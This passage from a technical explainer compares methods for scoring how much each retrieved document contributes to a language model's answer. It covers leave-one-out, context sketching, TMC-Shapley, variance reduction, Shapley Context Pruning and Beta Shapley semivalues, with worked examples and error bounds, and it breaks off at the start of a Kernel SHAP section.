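None of this helps with duplicates, because the target is still the drop from removing one piece. Liu and colleagues recommend deleting duplicates before scoring. This is sensible for identical text, but it doesn't settle how two publishers of the same text should share the score. For near-duplicates such as A and B, deleting one also loses the point that only that document makes.

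Yuan and colleagues instead had a model search for copies and covered all the copies it found at once. For three models, the share of answers that stayed correct fell from 76–86% to 32–38%. This drop was 78% as large as the drop from covering every copy they had labeled. The search found only about half of the pages with copies.

### Estimating every removal at once

Apart from caching, AttriBoT's shortcuts have no guaranteed limit on their errors. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that does. It estimates the effect of each single removal to within a user's chosen error ε, using on the order of √(log(1/ε))/ε evaluations in total, regardless of how many tokens the prompt has. The guarantee depends on an assumption called stability.

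The algorithm first makes deletion gradual. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, each token collects information from other tokens in proportion to "attention" weights. Liaw and colleagues multiply token i's attention weight by 1 − w(i), then scale the weights to sum to 1. The token is fully present when w(i) is 0 and completely removed when w(i) is 1. The other tokens keep their original position numbers, so the score excludes the effect of shifting them to earlier positions.

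The value v is now a smooth function of the n weights w(1) to w(n), with a Taylor series around the full prompt. The series starts with the constant v(all), followed by terms in single weights, terms in products of two weights, and so on. Predicting the result of deleting only token i requires the coefficients of w(i), w(i)², w(i)³ and higher powers. Backpropagation, the standard method for computing gradients, gives the coefficients of the single weights for all tokens in one pass. The second-degree coefficients are harder to compute because they form a table T with n² entries, although only the n diagonal entries, T(i,i), are needed here.

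A sketch avoids computing the whole table. The program draws a random number g(j) for every token and computes how the gradient changes when all the weights move in those proportions. For each token i, this gives the sum of T(i,j) × g(j) over all j. Multiplying by g(i) and averaging over many draws leaves T(i,i), because the random numbers are independent, so the other terms average to zero. Higher degrees work similarly but need complex random numbers. One sketch covers every token and every degree the program keeps.

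Stability ensures that a few sketches are enough. It requires the size of the degree-r coefficients, measured as the square root of the sum of their squares, to be at most α(B)/B^r for every positive number B, where α(B) does not depend on r. The guarantee uses B = 4, so the size is at most α(4)/4^r. The program can then ignore high degrees, and the unwanted terms in each sketch are small enough to average out quickly. The final error is at most ε × α(4).

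*How to sketch a learning algorithm* (Gunn, 2026) introduced stability to predict how a model would behave if its developers had left out some of the training data. Earlier methods often assumed that the effects of separate deletions add up. When they don't, these methods have an error that more computation can't remove. Stability allows interactions between deletions as long as the higher-degree terms shrink fast enough, so the error can be made as small as the user likes. Adapting Gunn's method directly to prompts would take on the order of log(n)/ε² evaluations. Liaw and colleagues need fewer because they sketch the gradient instead of v, which makes the estimates less noisy. They also find the tokens whose estimates are still the noisiest and evaluate those removals directly.

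They prove that no method can do better by more than a constant factor if it only requests values, gradients and directional derivatives of the gradient from the model. The proof uses functions with only second-degree terms, whose coefficients form a random table. The effects of deletion are then the table's diagonal entries, and each request gives only the table's product with one or two chosen vectors. With too few requests, many diagonal entries remain unknown, and at least one estimate is likely to be far off. A method that used the model's structure in some other way could still be faster.

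With the constants in the proof, reaching ε = 1/16 with a 99% chance of success would take about 19,500 evaluations. Removing pieces one by one takes fewer unless the prompt has more pieces than that. Proofs tend to use larger constants than necessary, so far fewer sketches may be enough in practice. But each sketch takes more computation than an ordinary run, and it requires access to the model's attention calculations and derivatives, which an interface that returns only text or token probabilities doesn't provide.

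Liaw and colleagues tested the algorithm on Llama-3.2-1B with a single prompt of 12 short passages. The question asked what color a heat-sensitive coating turns, and only the seventh passage had the answer. They directly measured the effect of removing that passage, because the gradient indicated that it was the most influential, and estimated the effects of removing the other 11 from eight sketches. Over 128 repetitions, the estimates varied less than those from the adapted version of Gunn's method with the same number of sketches. The coefficients also shrank in magnitude with each degree through the fourth, as required for stability.

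They call this a proof of concept and note that direct removal may be faster for 12 passages. It was also an easy test of stability, because they measured the coefficients with the seventh passage fixed in the prompt, and the other passages are about unrelated things, such as a bakery and a train timetable. Several passages containing the same answer would be a harder test, because the effect of removing one would depend heavily on the others.

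## TMC-Shapley: sampling random orders and stopping early

Truncated Monte Carlo Shapley (TMC-Shapley) samples what a document adds to subsets of every size, whereas leave-one-out measures only what it adds when all the others are present. TMC-Shapley uses permutation sampling, which averages over random orders of the documents and has variance but no bias. It also uses truncation, which stops orders early to reduce the number of model runs but introduces some bias.

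### Averaging over random orders

Permutation sampling has four steps:

1. Draw an order of the documents at random, with all n! orders equally likely.
2. Start with an empty prompt and add the documents in that order, computing v after each one.
3. Record each document's marginal contribution.
4. Repeat for M orders and average each document's M contributions.

Mann and Shapley used random orders in 1960 to analyze voting in the US Electoral College, according to *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation* (Mitchell, Cooper and colleagues, 2021).

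The Shapley value is a document's average contribution over all orders, so its expected contribution in one random order equals its Shapley value. The estimate is therefore unbiased for any M. In the three-document example, A's score after one order is 6, 1 or 7, but the average over many repetitions approaches its Shapley value of 3.67.

The likely size of the error depends on how much the contributions vary. If their standard deviation over all orders is σ, the average of M independent orders has this standard error (its typical distance from the true value):

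standard error = σ / √M

A's contributions in the six orders are 6, 6, 1, 1, 7 and 1, with a standard deviation of 2.69. Averaging over ten random orders gives A's score a standard error of about 0.85. C's contributions vary only between 2 and 3, so its standard error over ten orders is 0.15. Halving either error takes four times as many orders. A's exact score is one point above C's, but ten random orders would rank C above A about 12% of the time.

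σ is usually unknown, so people substitute the standard deviation of the sampled contributions. Jansma (2026), in *Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling*, uses it to put confidence intervals around scores for climate models, where each evaluation is a simulation. This estimate can mislead when M is small. If both of two sampled orders begin with A, A contributes 6 each time, so the estimated error is zero even though the score is 2.33 too high.

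Some Shapley properties hold exactly after a single order. The contributions in an order always sum to v(all) − v(none), so sampling preserves efficiency, and if chance raises A's score, it lowers the total of the other documents' scores by the same amount. A document that never changes v gets exactly zero. A proof in *Shapley Values* (2025) extends this to groups. If v is the sum of two parts, one depending only on documents 1 to 5 and the other only on documents 6 to 10, every order gives each group the correct total, and chance affects only how that total is divided within the group.

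Symmetry holds only on average over random orders. For example, the order A, B, C gives A 6 points and its near-duplicate B 1 point. With few sampled orders, two publishers with equivalent pages could receive very different payments by chance.

### What a budget buys

Every order starts at v(none) and ends at v(all), so a program needs to compute those two values only once. Each order of ten documents then takes nine new evaluations. Nematov and colleagues tested budgets of 32, 64 and 100 evaluations, enough for about 3, 7 and 11 orders. Different orders sometimes pass through the same subset, so a program that stores every result can complete 12 or 13 orders on average with 100 evaluations.

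These are small samples. With ten documents, a given document could join 512 subsets, and three orders cover at most three of them. Going from 3 orders to 11 cuts the standard error roughly in half. Even with 11 orders, a given document has a 31% chance of never coming first, in which case its score includes no direct measurement of its effect alone.

### How many orders guarantee a given error

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded random numbers, gives a guarantee that doesn't require knowing σ. Let r be the difference between the largest and smallest contributions a document can make. The chance that the average of M independent contributions is off by ε or more is at most 2 exp(−2Mε²/r²). The chance that this happens to at least one of n documents is at most n times as large. Setting that limit equal to δ, the acceptable risk of failure, and solving for M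 gives the number of orders:

M ≥ r² / (2ε²) × ln(2n/δ)

If v lies between 0 and 1 and is monotone, meaning that adding a document never lowers it, contributions also lie between 0 and 1, so r is at most 1. For an error of at most 0.1 on all ten documents with 95% confidence, M must be at least ln(400)/0.02, or about 300 orders. At nine evaluations per order, that is about 2,700 evaluations, compared with 1,024 for exact calculation. If documents can also lower v, contributions range from −1 to 1 and r can be as large as 2, so about 1,200 orders are needed.

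An error of 0.1 is at least as large as the average score here, because the ten scores sum to at most 1. *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* (Tamine, Vono and colleagues, 2026) shows that, under some smoothness assumptions, a training dataset's Shapley value typically falls in proportion to log(n)/n as the number of datasets n grows. Those assumptions may not suit documents in a prompt, but efficiency alone makes the average score fall as 1/n when v has a fixed maximum. A fixed error therefore becomes less acceptable as the number of documents grows.

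The bound gives a number of orders that is enough for every v with the stated range, but a particular question may need fewer. If the contributions have a standard deviation of 0.2, a normal approximation gives about 32 orders, or 290 evaluations, for the same error and confidence. The number needed also varies by document. *Variance reduced Shapley value estimation for trustworthy data valuation* (2022) states the bound with a separate range for each player. In the example, A's contributions have a range of 6 and C's a range of 1, so C needs 1/36 as many orders for the same guarantee. However, nobody knows these ranges before running the model.

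The figure of 2,700 also counts repeated subsets. Three hundred random orders of ten documents pass through only about 830 distinct subsets. A user who has evaluated those is better off evaluating the other 200 or so as well, which gives exact scores.

As the number of documents grows, sampling soon needs fewer evaluations than exact calculation, because the required number of orders grows only logarithmically with n. At 12 documents the bound is about 3,400 evaluations, compared with 4,096 for exact calculation. At 20 documents it is about 6,400, compared with more than a million. Ye and Yoganarasimhan note that random orders match the best possible rate up to a constant factor if v can be anything within its range. To do much better, a method has to exploit some regularity in v or get more information from each evaluation.

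### Stopping an order early

Ghorbani and Zou (2019) devised TMC-Shapley in *What is your data worth?* to score training examples. There, v(S) is the performance of a model trained on the examples in S, so each evaluation means training a model, and one order of 1,000 examples takes about 1,000 training runs. They reasoned that one more example hardly changes a model already trained on several hundred. Their algorithm therefore compares v for the examples added so far with v(all) before adding the next one. Once the gap is below a chosen tolerance, it assigns a contribution of zero to every remaining example in that order.

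In the three-document example, the full set is worth 10. With a tolerance of 1.5, TMC-Shapley stops evaluating an order after two documents if together they are worth more than 8.5.

| Order | v after two documents | A gets | B gets | C gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 7 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| A, C, B | 9 (stop) | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| B, A, C | 7 | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| B, C, A | 9 (stop) | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| C, A, B | 9 (stop) | 7 | 0 | 2 |
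| C, B, A | 9 (stop) | 0 | 7 | 2 |
| Average | | 3.33 | 3.33 | 2.67 |

A and B each lose 0.33, C keeps its exact score, and the sum falls from 10 to 9.33. Sampling more orders can't remove this bias. With fewer than about 80 orders, though, the bias in A's score is smaller than its standard error from random sampling.

Truncation saves no evaluations in this example because it skips only the last document, and the program has already stored the value after that document, v(all). But if a typical order of ten documents stopped after four, it would take four new evaluations instead of nine. A budget of 100 evaluations would then cover about 24 orders instead of 11, and the standard error would fall by about a third.

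Stopping early is a good tradeoff when v has diminishing returns. Suppose one retrieved page answers the question and the other nine add little. Once that page is added, v is close to v(all), and evaluating the rest of the order would mostly show that the other pages add nothing. If v is monotone, the skipped contributions in an order sum to less than the tolerance, so stopping early can't lower any score by more than that. Dividing the remaining gap equally among the skipped documents would restore efficiency without more model runs, but irrelevant documents would get a share.

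The exact stopping rule matters when documents depend on each other. In the earlier film example, D names the director and E gives the director's birthplace, so v stays at 0 until both are present. The algorithm correctly continues through the order, because 0 is far from v(all). But Ghorbani and Zou's main text describes stopping once the marginal contributions become small. A program written from that description would stop after the first of the two documents added nothing, and both would score zero.

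Comparing v with v(all) can still fail when some documents lower v. Suppose that F adds 6 points by itself, D and E add 4 only when together they complete a chain of reasoning, and G contains a mistake that costs 4 points. The full set is worth 6 more than no documents. If F comes first, v has already reached v(all), so the algorithm stops before measuring the gain from D and E or the harm from G. The exact scores are 6 for F, 2 each for D and E, and −4 for G. With a tolerance of 1.5, truncation gives 6, 1.17, 1.17 and −2.33, however many orders the program samples. Both sets of scores sum to 6, so checking the sum wouldn't expose the error. An engineer looking for the document that misled the model would see G's harm understated.

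Even without a harmful document, truncation can miss the end of a chain if completing the chain adds less value than the tolerance. That could happen when an answer has several parts and the chain supplies only a small one.

Ghorbani and Zou set the tolerance from the noise in v, which they estimate by resampling the test questions. With a single question there is no test set to resample, so the nearest equivalent is to generate the answer from the full set of documents several times, grade each one, and use the spread of the grades. If v is the log-probability of a fixed answer, it has almost no noise, and the tolerance depends only on how much bias is acceptable.

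The evidence in "Data Shapley" that truncation does little harm comes from training data. On synthetic sets of 4 to 14 examples, the correlation between TMC-Shapley and exact scores was 0.984 to 0.995. A harsher test used sets of 100 or 1,000 examples and evaluated only the first quarter of each order. The resulting ranking still had a correlation of around 0.8 with the ranking from complete orders, but many of those examples presumably taught the model much the same thing. With ten retrieved documents, the first quarter of an order is only two or three documents, and answering a question may well require a fourth.

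### Pairing each order with its reverse

Sampling can also improve without any bias if the orders are less haphazard. One simple method, which Patel and colleagues include among their baselines, follows each random order with its reverse. A document that came early in one then comes late in the other. With K pairs, the variance of a document's score is:

variance = (σ² + γ) / 2K

Here γ is the covariance between the document's contribution in an order and its contribution in the reverse order. With 2K independent orders the variance is σ²/(2K), so pairing each order with its reverse lowers the variance when γ is negative. Jansma points out that it raises the variance when γ is positive.

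The three-document example has three pairs of orders, in which A's average contributions are 3.5, 3.5 and 4. Five random pairs give a standard error of 0.11, compared with 0.85 for ten independent orders. The error is so much smaller because B comes before A exactly once in every pair. Any effect that depends on only two documents, such as the overlap between A and B, is therefore split equally between them, as the Shapley value requires. Only effects that involve three or more documents leave any error. One pair gives the exact scores for two exact duplicates, or for D and E when nothing else interacts with them.

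Pairing helps less when there are more copies of a document. If the copies are exact, only the first to arrive adds anything, and pairing lowers the variance by a third with four copies and by a ninth with ten. *Efficient Shapley Performance Attribution for Least-Squares Regression* (2023) reports a similar pattern in tests on linear regression, with input variables as the players. Estimates from paired orders often converged more than twice as fast, but pairing helped little when the data were poorly conditioned, which happens when some variables are close to linear combinations of others.

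Pairing each order with its reverse does harm if, for instance, any two of three documents are enough to answer a question. The second document in the order then gets all the credit. Reversing the order leaves that document in the middle, so the reversed order only repeats the first result.

### Covering every position

Random orders can also miss some positions, for example by never putting a document first. Stratified sampling prevents this by fixing how many of a document's contributions come from each subset size. In the example, A adds 6 on its own, 4 on average after one other document and 1 after two. These differences between sizes account for 58% of the variance in A's contributions, and stratifying removes that part. *Variance reduced Shapley value estimation for trustworthy data valuation* proves that, with a suitable number of samples at each size, the estimate's variance is never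 higher than with the same number of contributions from random orders.

That comparison counts contributions, which can take different numbers of model runs. A random order of ten documents yields ten contributions for nine new evaluations, but a contribution drawn separately for one document can take two. Rotation avoids the extra evaluations by starting with a random order and repeatedly moving the first document to the end until every document has held every position once. For ten documents, this takes ten orders and 92 evaluations, including v(none) and v(all), which fits a budget of 100. In the three-document example, a full rotation gives A either 4.67 or 2.67, an error of 1 either way, while three independent orders have a standard error of 1.55.

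The estimator in *Approximating the Shapley Value without Marginal Contributions* (2023) uses each evaluated subset to update an average for every document. For each document and subset size, it keeps one average of v for subsets that include the document and another for subsets that don't, and computes the document's score from the differences. For a fixed number of evaluations, the bound on its mean squared error grows with log n, whereas earlier bounds grew with n. This assumes that the variance within each size stays bounded as documents are added.

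Mitchell and colleagues choose each new order to differ from those already sampled. They measure the similarity of two orders by counting the pairs of documents that appear in the same relative order in both. Under certain conditions, the error of this method, called kernel herding, falls in proportion to 1/M instead of 1/√M, where M is the number of orders. Choosing the orders takes some computation but no model runs, which makes the method attractive when each run takes a lot of computation. However, the faster rate describes large M, so it is weak evidence about the error with three or eleven orders.

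### Shapley Context Pruning

Sampling hundreds of orders is practical if v is quick enough to compute. *Shapley Context Pruning* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) estimates the value of a set of sentences with a network of about 3 million parameters instead of the language model. The network turns each sentence, together with the question, into a vector, adds up the vectors for the set, and converts the sum into a single value. Permutation sampling, with 50 orders by default and no truncation, then scores each sentence, and the system discards the lowest-scoring ones before the language model reads the rest. When it removed about half the context for questions in HotpotQA, a set that requires combining facts from several Wikipedia pages, GPT-5.4's share of exactly correct answers fell from 79.1% to 77.4%.

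Chen and colleagues prove an error bound that separates the sampling error from the network's error. Suppose the true v and the network's version both lie between 0 and B, and differ by at most η on any subset. With probability 1 − δ, every score is then within this distance of the true Shapley value:

B × √(2 ln(2n/δ) / M) + 2η

The square root comes from Hoeffding's inequality with r = 2B, because adding a sentence can lower the network's value. The other term comes from additivity: the true v is the network's v plus an error function, so the true Shapley value is the network's Shapley value plus that of the error function. Each marginal contribution in the error function is the difference between two errors of at most η in absolute value, so it is at most 2η in absolute value.

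The guarantee is weak at the default setting. With ten sentences, B = 1, 95% confidence and 50 orders, the sampling term alone is 0.49, or about half the full scale. A second theorem guarantees choosing the correct top k sentences, but this requires about 4,800 orders when the true scores on either side of the cutoff differ by 0.1 and the network is perfect. For ten sentences, it would be simpler to run the small network on all 1,024 subsets, which removes the sampling error.

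The 2η term is a bigger problem because nobody has measured η. Chen and colleagues use human labels to train the network to give supporting sentences higher Shapley values than distractors, and never train it on how well a language model answers from a given subset. Its scores may be useful for ranking sentences, but the theorem can't establish that they are close to Shapley values for the language model's answer.

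Their tests suggest that the network soon becomes the main source of error as the number of orders grows. They trained it on one set of questions and tested it on 612 questions from HotpotQA. Supporting sentences ranked above distractors in 71.9% of pairs with 10 orders, 75.0% with 50 and 75.2% with 150. BM25, a standard keyword-matching formula, reached 78.7% without Shapley values.

Sampling error still worsened the results at 50 orders in a test with five relevant sentences hidden in a long text. Using the same network, leave-one-out kept all five in 68.5% of cases, averaged over three levels of pruning, compared with 65.5% for 50 random orders. Sampling needed about 500 orders to match leave-one-out. Leave-one-out did worse on an example that Chen and colleagues wrote to include duplicates, in which two sentences gave the current dose of a painkiller as 8 mg. It scored them 0 and 0.1,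 about the same as a sentence about hallway lights, while permutation sampling scored them 0.7 and 0.8.

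## Beta Shapley: weighting subsets by size

Leave-one-out and the Shapley value differ in how they weight subsets of different sizes. Beta Shapley lets the user choose the weights with two numbers, a and b. For almost every choice of a and b, it measures a different quantity from the Shapley value, although it is often listed as a method for approximating Shapley values.

### Semivalues

A semivalue starts from a weight q(s) for each subset size s from 0 to n − 1, with the weights summing to 1. It averages a document's marginal contributions over all subsets of each size, then combines the averages:

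score(i) = sum over s of q(s) × [ average of v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) over all S of size s without i ]

*Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (2026) describes a semivalue as the expected contribution when the subset size is drawn at random with probabilities q(s). The Shapley value has q(s) = 1/n for every size. Leave-one-out has q(n − 1) = 1 and zero elsewhere, so it is also a semivalue, as Chi, Wu and colleagues point out in *Unifying and Optimizing Data Values for Selection via Sequential Decision-Making* (2026).

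Every semivalue satisfies additivity, symmetry and the null player condition. Only the Shapley value also satisfies efficiency.

### Why small subsets matter more for training data

Kwon and Zou (2021), in *Beta Shapley*, deliberately gave up efficiency. Like Ghorbani and Zou, they scored training examples, and each further example tends to change the trained model less. When v is a log-likelihood, the change typically shrinks in inverse proportion to the square of the number of examples. The measured contribution also varies with which other examples happen to be in the dataset. For small subsets, they prove that the variance of its average grows with the square of the subset size, so the signal weakens as the noise increases.

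The Beta Shapley paper checked this on 200 training examples, 10% of them deliberately mislabeled. The correctly labeled examples contributed clearly more than the mislabeled ones when added to small subsets. In subsets of more than about 150 examples, the contributions of the two groups were indistinguishable, yet the Shapley value gives those sizes a quarter of its weight.

Kwon and Zou argue against requiring efficiency because multiplying every score by a constant changes the sum but not the ranking, and they need only the ranking. But new weights can also reorder the scores, so this argument doesn't show that changing the weights is harmless. Their experiments are better support. Over 15 datasets, Beta(16,1), a setting that favors small subsets, found mislabeled examples with an average F1 score (which combines precision and recall, with 1 as perfect) of 0.458, compared with 0.411 for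 Shapley values and 0.178 for leave-one-out. Kwon and Zou kept sampling until independent runs agreed very closely, so Beta(16,1) probably did better because it measured something more useful for this task, not because it estimated the Shapley value faster.

### The weights for ten documents

Beta Shapley takes its weights from the beta distribution, a family of distributions on the numbers from 0 to 1:

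q(s) = C(n − 1, s) × B(s + b, n − 1 − s + a) / B(a, b)

C(n − 1, s) is the number of subsets of size s that the other documents can form, and B is the Beta function. An equivalent procedure is to draw a probability t from the beta distribution, then include each of the other documents in the prompt with probability t. The mean of t is b/(a + b), so a large a favors small subsets and a large b favors large ones.

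The weights also follow from ordinary arithmetic. When b = 1, the weight on the empty set is a/(n − 1 + a), which for Beta(16,1) and ten documents is 16/25, or 0.64. A recursion in *Exact and Certified Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Regression* (2026) leads from each size to the next. Written for the total weight on a size, it is:

q(s) = q(s − 1) × (n − s)/s × (s − 1 + b)/(n − 1 − s + a)

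For s = 1 this gives 0.64 × 9 × 1/24 = 0.24. The table shows the weights for four settings.

| Other documents present | Beta(1,1), Shapley | Beta(4,1) | Beta(16,1) | Beta(1,4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.006 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.08 |
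| 6 | 0.10 | 0.03 | under 0.001 | 0.12 |
| 7 | 0.10 | 0.01 | under 0.001 | 0.17 |
| 8 | 0.10 | 0.006 | under 0.001 | 0.23 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.001 | under 0.001 | 0.31 |

Under Beta(16,1), the contribution that leave-one-out measures gets a weight of about one in two million. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) explains that raising a and b together makes the weights of individual subsets more equal, which moves the score toward the Banzhaf value, where every subset has the same weight. Raising them together does not shift weight toward smaller or larger subsets.

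Chi and colleagues write the two parameters in the opposite order from Kwon and Zou, so their Beta(16,1) gives a weight of 0.64 to the set of all nine other documents. Reusing code therefore requires checking which order it uses.

### Does the reason carry over to documents?

The argument about noise in training data mostly doesn't apply to retrieved documents. That noise comes from treating the other examples as a random sample from a large population, whereas the retrieved documents are the particular ten that the user wants to score. When v is a log-probability, it has almost no noise, so even a small contribution to a large subset is real.

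A document's average contribution doesn't have to shrink as the subset grows, either. In the three-document example, A's falls, much as a training example's would, but C's rises. The contribution of a document that completes a chain of reasoning also rises.

When v does have noise, favoring small subsets can make the scores noisier. Suppose a judge has graded all 1,024 subsets of ten documents, and each grade has an independent random error with a standard deviation of one point. The resulting error is 0.22 points in a Shapley value, 0.91 in a Beta(16,1) score and 1.41 in a leave-one-out score. Beta(16,1) depends heavily on the grades for the document alone and for no documents, while the Shapley value averages over many grades. Even without the errors that shift every document's score equally, the Beta(16,1) error is about four times the Shapley error.

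*DemoShapley* (2024) comes closer to the retrieval setting because its players are worked examples in a prompt. It includes a variant that favors small subsets because context length and cost limit how many examples a prompt can hold. This reason is sensible for choosing a few examples from a larger pool, but weaker for retrieved documents that were all in the prompt when the model answered.

### A different target

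The three-document example shows how far the scores can move:

| Weighting | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(16,1) | 5.76 | 5.76 | 2.11 | 13.63 |
| Beta(4,1) | 5.13 | 5.13 | 2.33 | 12.60 |
| Beta(1,1), Shapley | 3.67 | 3.67 | 2.67 | 10.00 |
| Beta(1,2) | 2.83 | 2.83 | 2.83 | 8.50 |
| Beta(1,4) | 2.13 | 2.13 | 2.93 | 7.20 |
| Beta(1,16) | 1.35 | 1.35 | 2.99 | 5.69 |
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 5.00 |

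With three documents, Beta(4,1) gives the three subset sizes weights of 0.67, 0.27 and 0.07. A's score is therefore 0.67 × 6 + 0.27 × 4 + 0.07 × 1, or 5.13. As b rises, the scores approach leave-one-out. All three documents tie at Beta(1,2), and C ranks first for larger b.

These scores are exact, computed without sampling. An estimator of Beta(4,1) converges to 5.13 for document A, 1.47 above its Shapley value of 3.67, so taking more samples cannot remove the difference. The typical distance between the estimate and A's Shapley value is 1.61 with ten sampled contributions and 1.48 with a hundred. When averaging over random orders, the typical distance is 0.85 with ten and 0.27 with a hundred.

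Beta Shapley can change the ranking of documents as well as the scale of their scores, so even measures that compare only rankings, such as Kendall's tau, can show a difference from Shapley. Suppose that D and E from the film example are again worth 10 points only together, and that document F adds 4 points to any subset. The Shapley values are 5, 5 and 4. Under Beta(4,1), the chance that E is already in the prompt when D joins is 1/5 instead of 1/2, so D and E score 2 each and F comes first. These scores stay the same however many irrelevant documents the retriever adds. Taking more samples would not restore the Shapley order, because the estimates would converge to the Beta(4,1) scores.

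As with leave-one-out, the difference disappears if each document adds the same amount to every subset.

### The mismatch in tests on retrieved documents

Nematov and colleagues compared Beta Shapley with other methods for approximating exact Shapley values. They say it aims to sample more efficiently, because very small and very large subsets contribute most to the variance of Shapley estimates. As they describe it, the method draws a subset size from a Beta(α, β) distribution, draws a subset of that size and records the marginal contribution. They don't give values for α and β or mention correcting for drawing some sizes more often than others.

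Without a correction, this procedure estimates a semivalue with whatever weights the draws produce. Getting Shapley values would require multiplying each contribution by (1/n)/q(s). With Beta(16,1) and ten documents, a contribution to the set of all nine others would need a factor of about 200,000, which makes the correction useless in practice. The description also fits Beta(16,1) poorly, because a beta distribution favors both ends only when both parameters are below 1. Beta(0.5,0.5), for example, would put probability 0.19 on the empty set and 0.19 on the full set of others.

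Between 32 and 100 evaluations, the other sampling methods steadily approached the exact Shapley ranking, while Beta Shapley improved only marginally and by one measure got worse. A difference in targets would explain this. *Document Attribution in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), a set of slides on the same work, concludes that TMC-Shapley and Beta Shapley "need more samples". That is right for TMC-Shapley, apart from its truncation bias, but more samples won't help Beta Shapley if it is converging to values other than the Shapley values.

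Leave-one-out also ranked the documents quite differently from exact Shapley values, even though it has no sampling error when v is a log-probability. This is indirect evidence that the choice of subset sizes matters on these questions.

This explanation is likely but untested. Beta Shapley may instead be noisy at these budgets. A separately drawn contribution can take two evaluations, in which case 100 evaluations give each of ten documents only five contributions. But noise should shrink as the budget triples, so it would explain low accuracy better than flat accuracy. A programming error is also possible.

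The test would need no new model runs. Computing the exact Shapley values already required v for all 1,024 subsets, and those values of v also give exact Beta(a,b) scores for any a and b. If the estimates approach the exact Beta(a,b) scores but not the Shapley values as the budget grows, the mismatch is the cause.

### Estimating a semivalue

Kwon and Zou's algorithm picks a subset size uniformly at random, draws a random subset of that size, and multiplies the document's marginal contribution by n × q(s). The average of these products is an unbiased estimate of the Beta Shapley score. The algorithm wastes many evaluations when the weights are uneven. For ten documents under Beta(16,1), 60% of the draws include four or more other documents, but those sizes carry 1% of the weight.

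Drawing the sizes with probabilities q(s) avoids this and makes the multiplication unnecessary. *Seeing Through Distractions* (Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera, 2026) describes this form of sampling for semivalues in general. For Beta(16,1), sampling may not be needed for most of the score. Only 56 subsets contain at most two of the ten documents, and evaluating them all gives the exact value of the terms that carry 88% of the weight.

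A program that has already sampled random orders for Shapley values can reuse the same records to estimate Beta Shapley scores. It multiplies each contribution by n × q(s), where s is the number of documents earlier in the order. For Beta(4,1) with three documents, the multipliers are 2, 0.8 and 0.2. A's weighted contributions in the six orders then average 5.13, which is the correct score. Truncated orders work poorly for weightings that favor large subsets, because truncation skips contributions to large subsets.

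A program can also use each evaluation of v to estimate every document's value. Document i's semivalue is a weighted sum of v over all subsets, with positive coefficients for subsets that contain i and negative ones for the rest. To estimate it, the program can sample subsets with known probabilities, multiply each sampled subset's v by its coefficient, divide by the subset's probability, and average the results. Switching to another semivalue changes only the coefficients, provided that the sampling can reach every subset the new one uses.

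Regression can also be used to compute Beta Shapley scores. *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses an earlier theorem that a document's score under any semivalue equals its coefficient in a weighted linear fit to v, plus a constant that is the same for every document. For Beta(4,1) in the three-document example, the fit covers the single documents, each weighted 0.8, and the pairs, each weighted 0.2. The coefficients are 4.6, 4.6 and 1.8, each 0.53 below the Beta Shapley score, so they rank the documents correctly without the constant.

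Recent theory puts these approaches on one scale. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint*, show that many weighted-average and regression estimators have nearly the same form of error. With m sampled subsets, the mean squared error of a document's score is approximately:

(1/m) × variance of { [c(S)/p(S)] × [v(S) − h(S)] }

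Here c(S) is the coefficient of v(S) in the document's score, p(S) is the probability of sampling S, and h is a surrogate model of v, which some estimators fit explicitly and others use implicitly. The error is small if h predicts v well, or if the program most often samples subsets with large coefficients and large prediction errors. The paper's estimator, EASE, uses part of the budget to learn both h and p, and had lower error than existing methods at equal budgets for a range of semivalues.

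*Adalina* (2026) cites a 2024 algorithm called one-for-all, which needs on the order of (n/ε²) × log(n/δ) evaluations to estimate any commonly used semivalue with error ε and failure probability δ. In terms of growth rate, Beta Shapley is therefore no harder to estimate than the Shapley value. This rate omits constants, so it is of little use for ten documents and a budget of 100 evaluations. Computing the exact values for ten documents takes only 1,024 evaluations.

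### When to use other weights for documents

The weights should match the prompts the user cares about. If an engineer plans to cut retrieval from ten documents to three, each remaining document will share the prompt with two others, so contributions to subsets of size two matter. A semivalue can put all its weight on that size, and the weights need not come from a beta distribution. To find documents that could answer the question alone, the engineer should put all the weight on the empty set, which takes n + 1 evaluations for n documents.

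A search for harmful documents should give more weight to large subsets. Suppose an outdated price list raises an answer's score by 5 points on its own, the current list raises it by 10, and both together raise it by 8. The old list adds 5 to an empty prompt but subtracts 2 when the current list is already there. Its Shapley value is 1.5, while Beta(4,1), which favors small subsets, gives it 3.6 and Beta(1,4), which favors large ones, gives it −0.6. Nagarajan and colleagues study the same problem in image classifiers, where a feature can support a label when most of the image is hidden but weaken it when the whole image is visible. They prove that if a feature's average contribution falls as more of the image appears, shifting weight toward larger subsets lowers its score.

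The training-data experiments support the same conclusion. Beta(16,1) was best for choosing which examples to add to a small set, but plain Shapley values were slightly better for choosing which to remove from the full set.

Unequal weights are poorly suited to dividing payments among publishers, because the scores no longer sum to the value of the answer. A platform could rescale the scores, but each document's share would still depend on the weighting. In the three-document example, C's share is 27% under Shapley and 19% under Beta(4,1), which gives small subsets more weight. C's publisher could reasonably object to that weighting, since the model read all three documents.

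## Kernel SHAP: fitting a weighted linear model

Kernel SHAP estimates the ordinary Shapley value by fitting a linear model to v instead of averaging marginal contributions. In this model, each document adds a fixed number of points whenever it is in the prompt, and that number is its score. With the right weights on the subsets, these coefficients are exactly the Shapley values, even though the linear model usually describes v poorly because documents overlap and depend on each other.

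### The theorem

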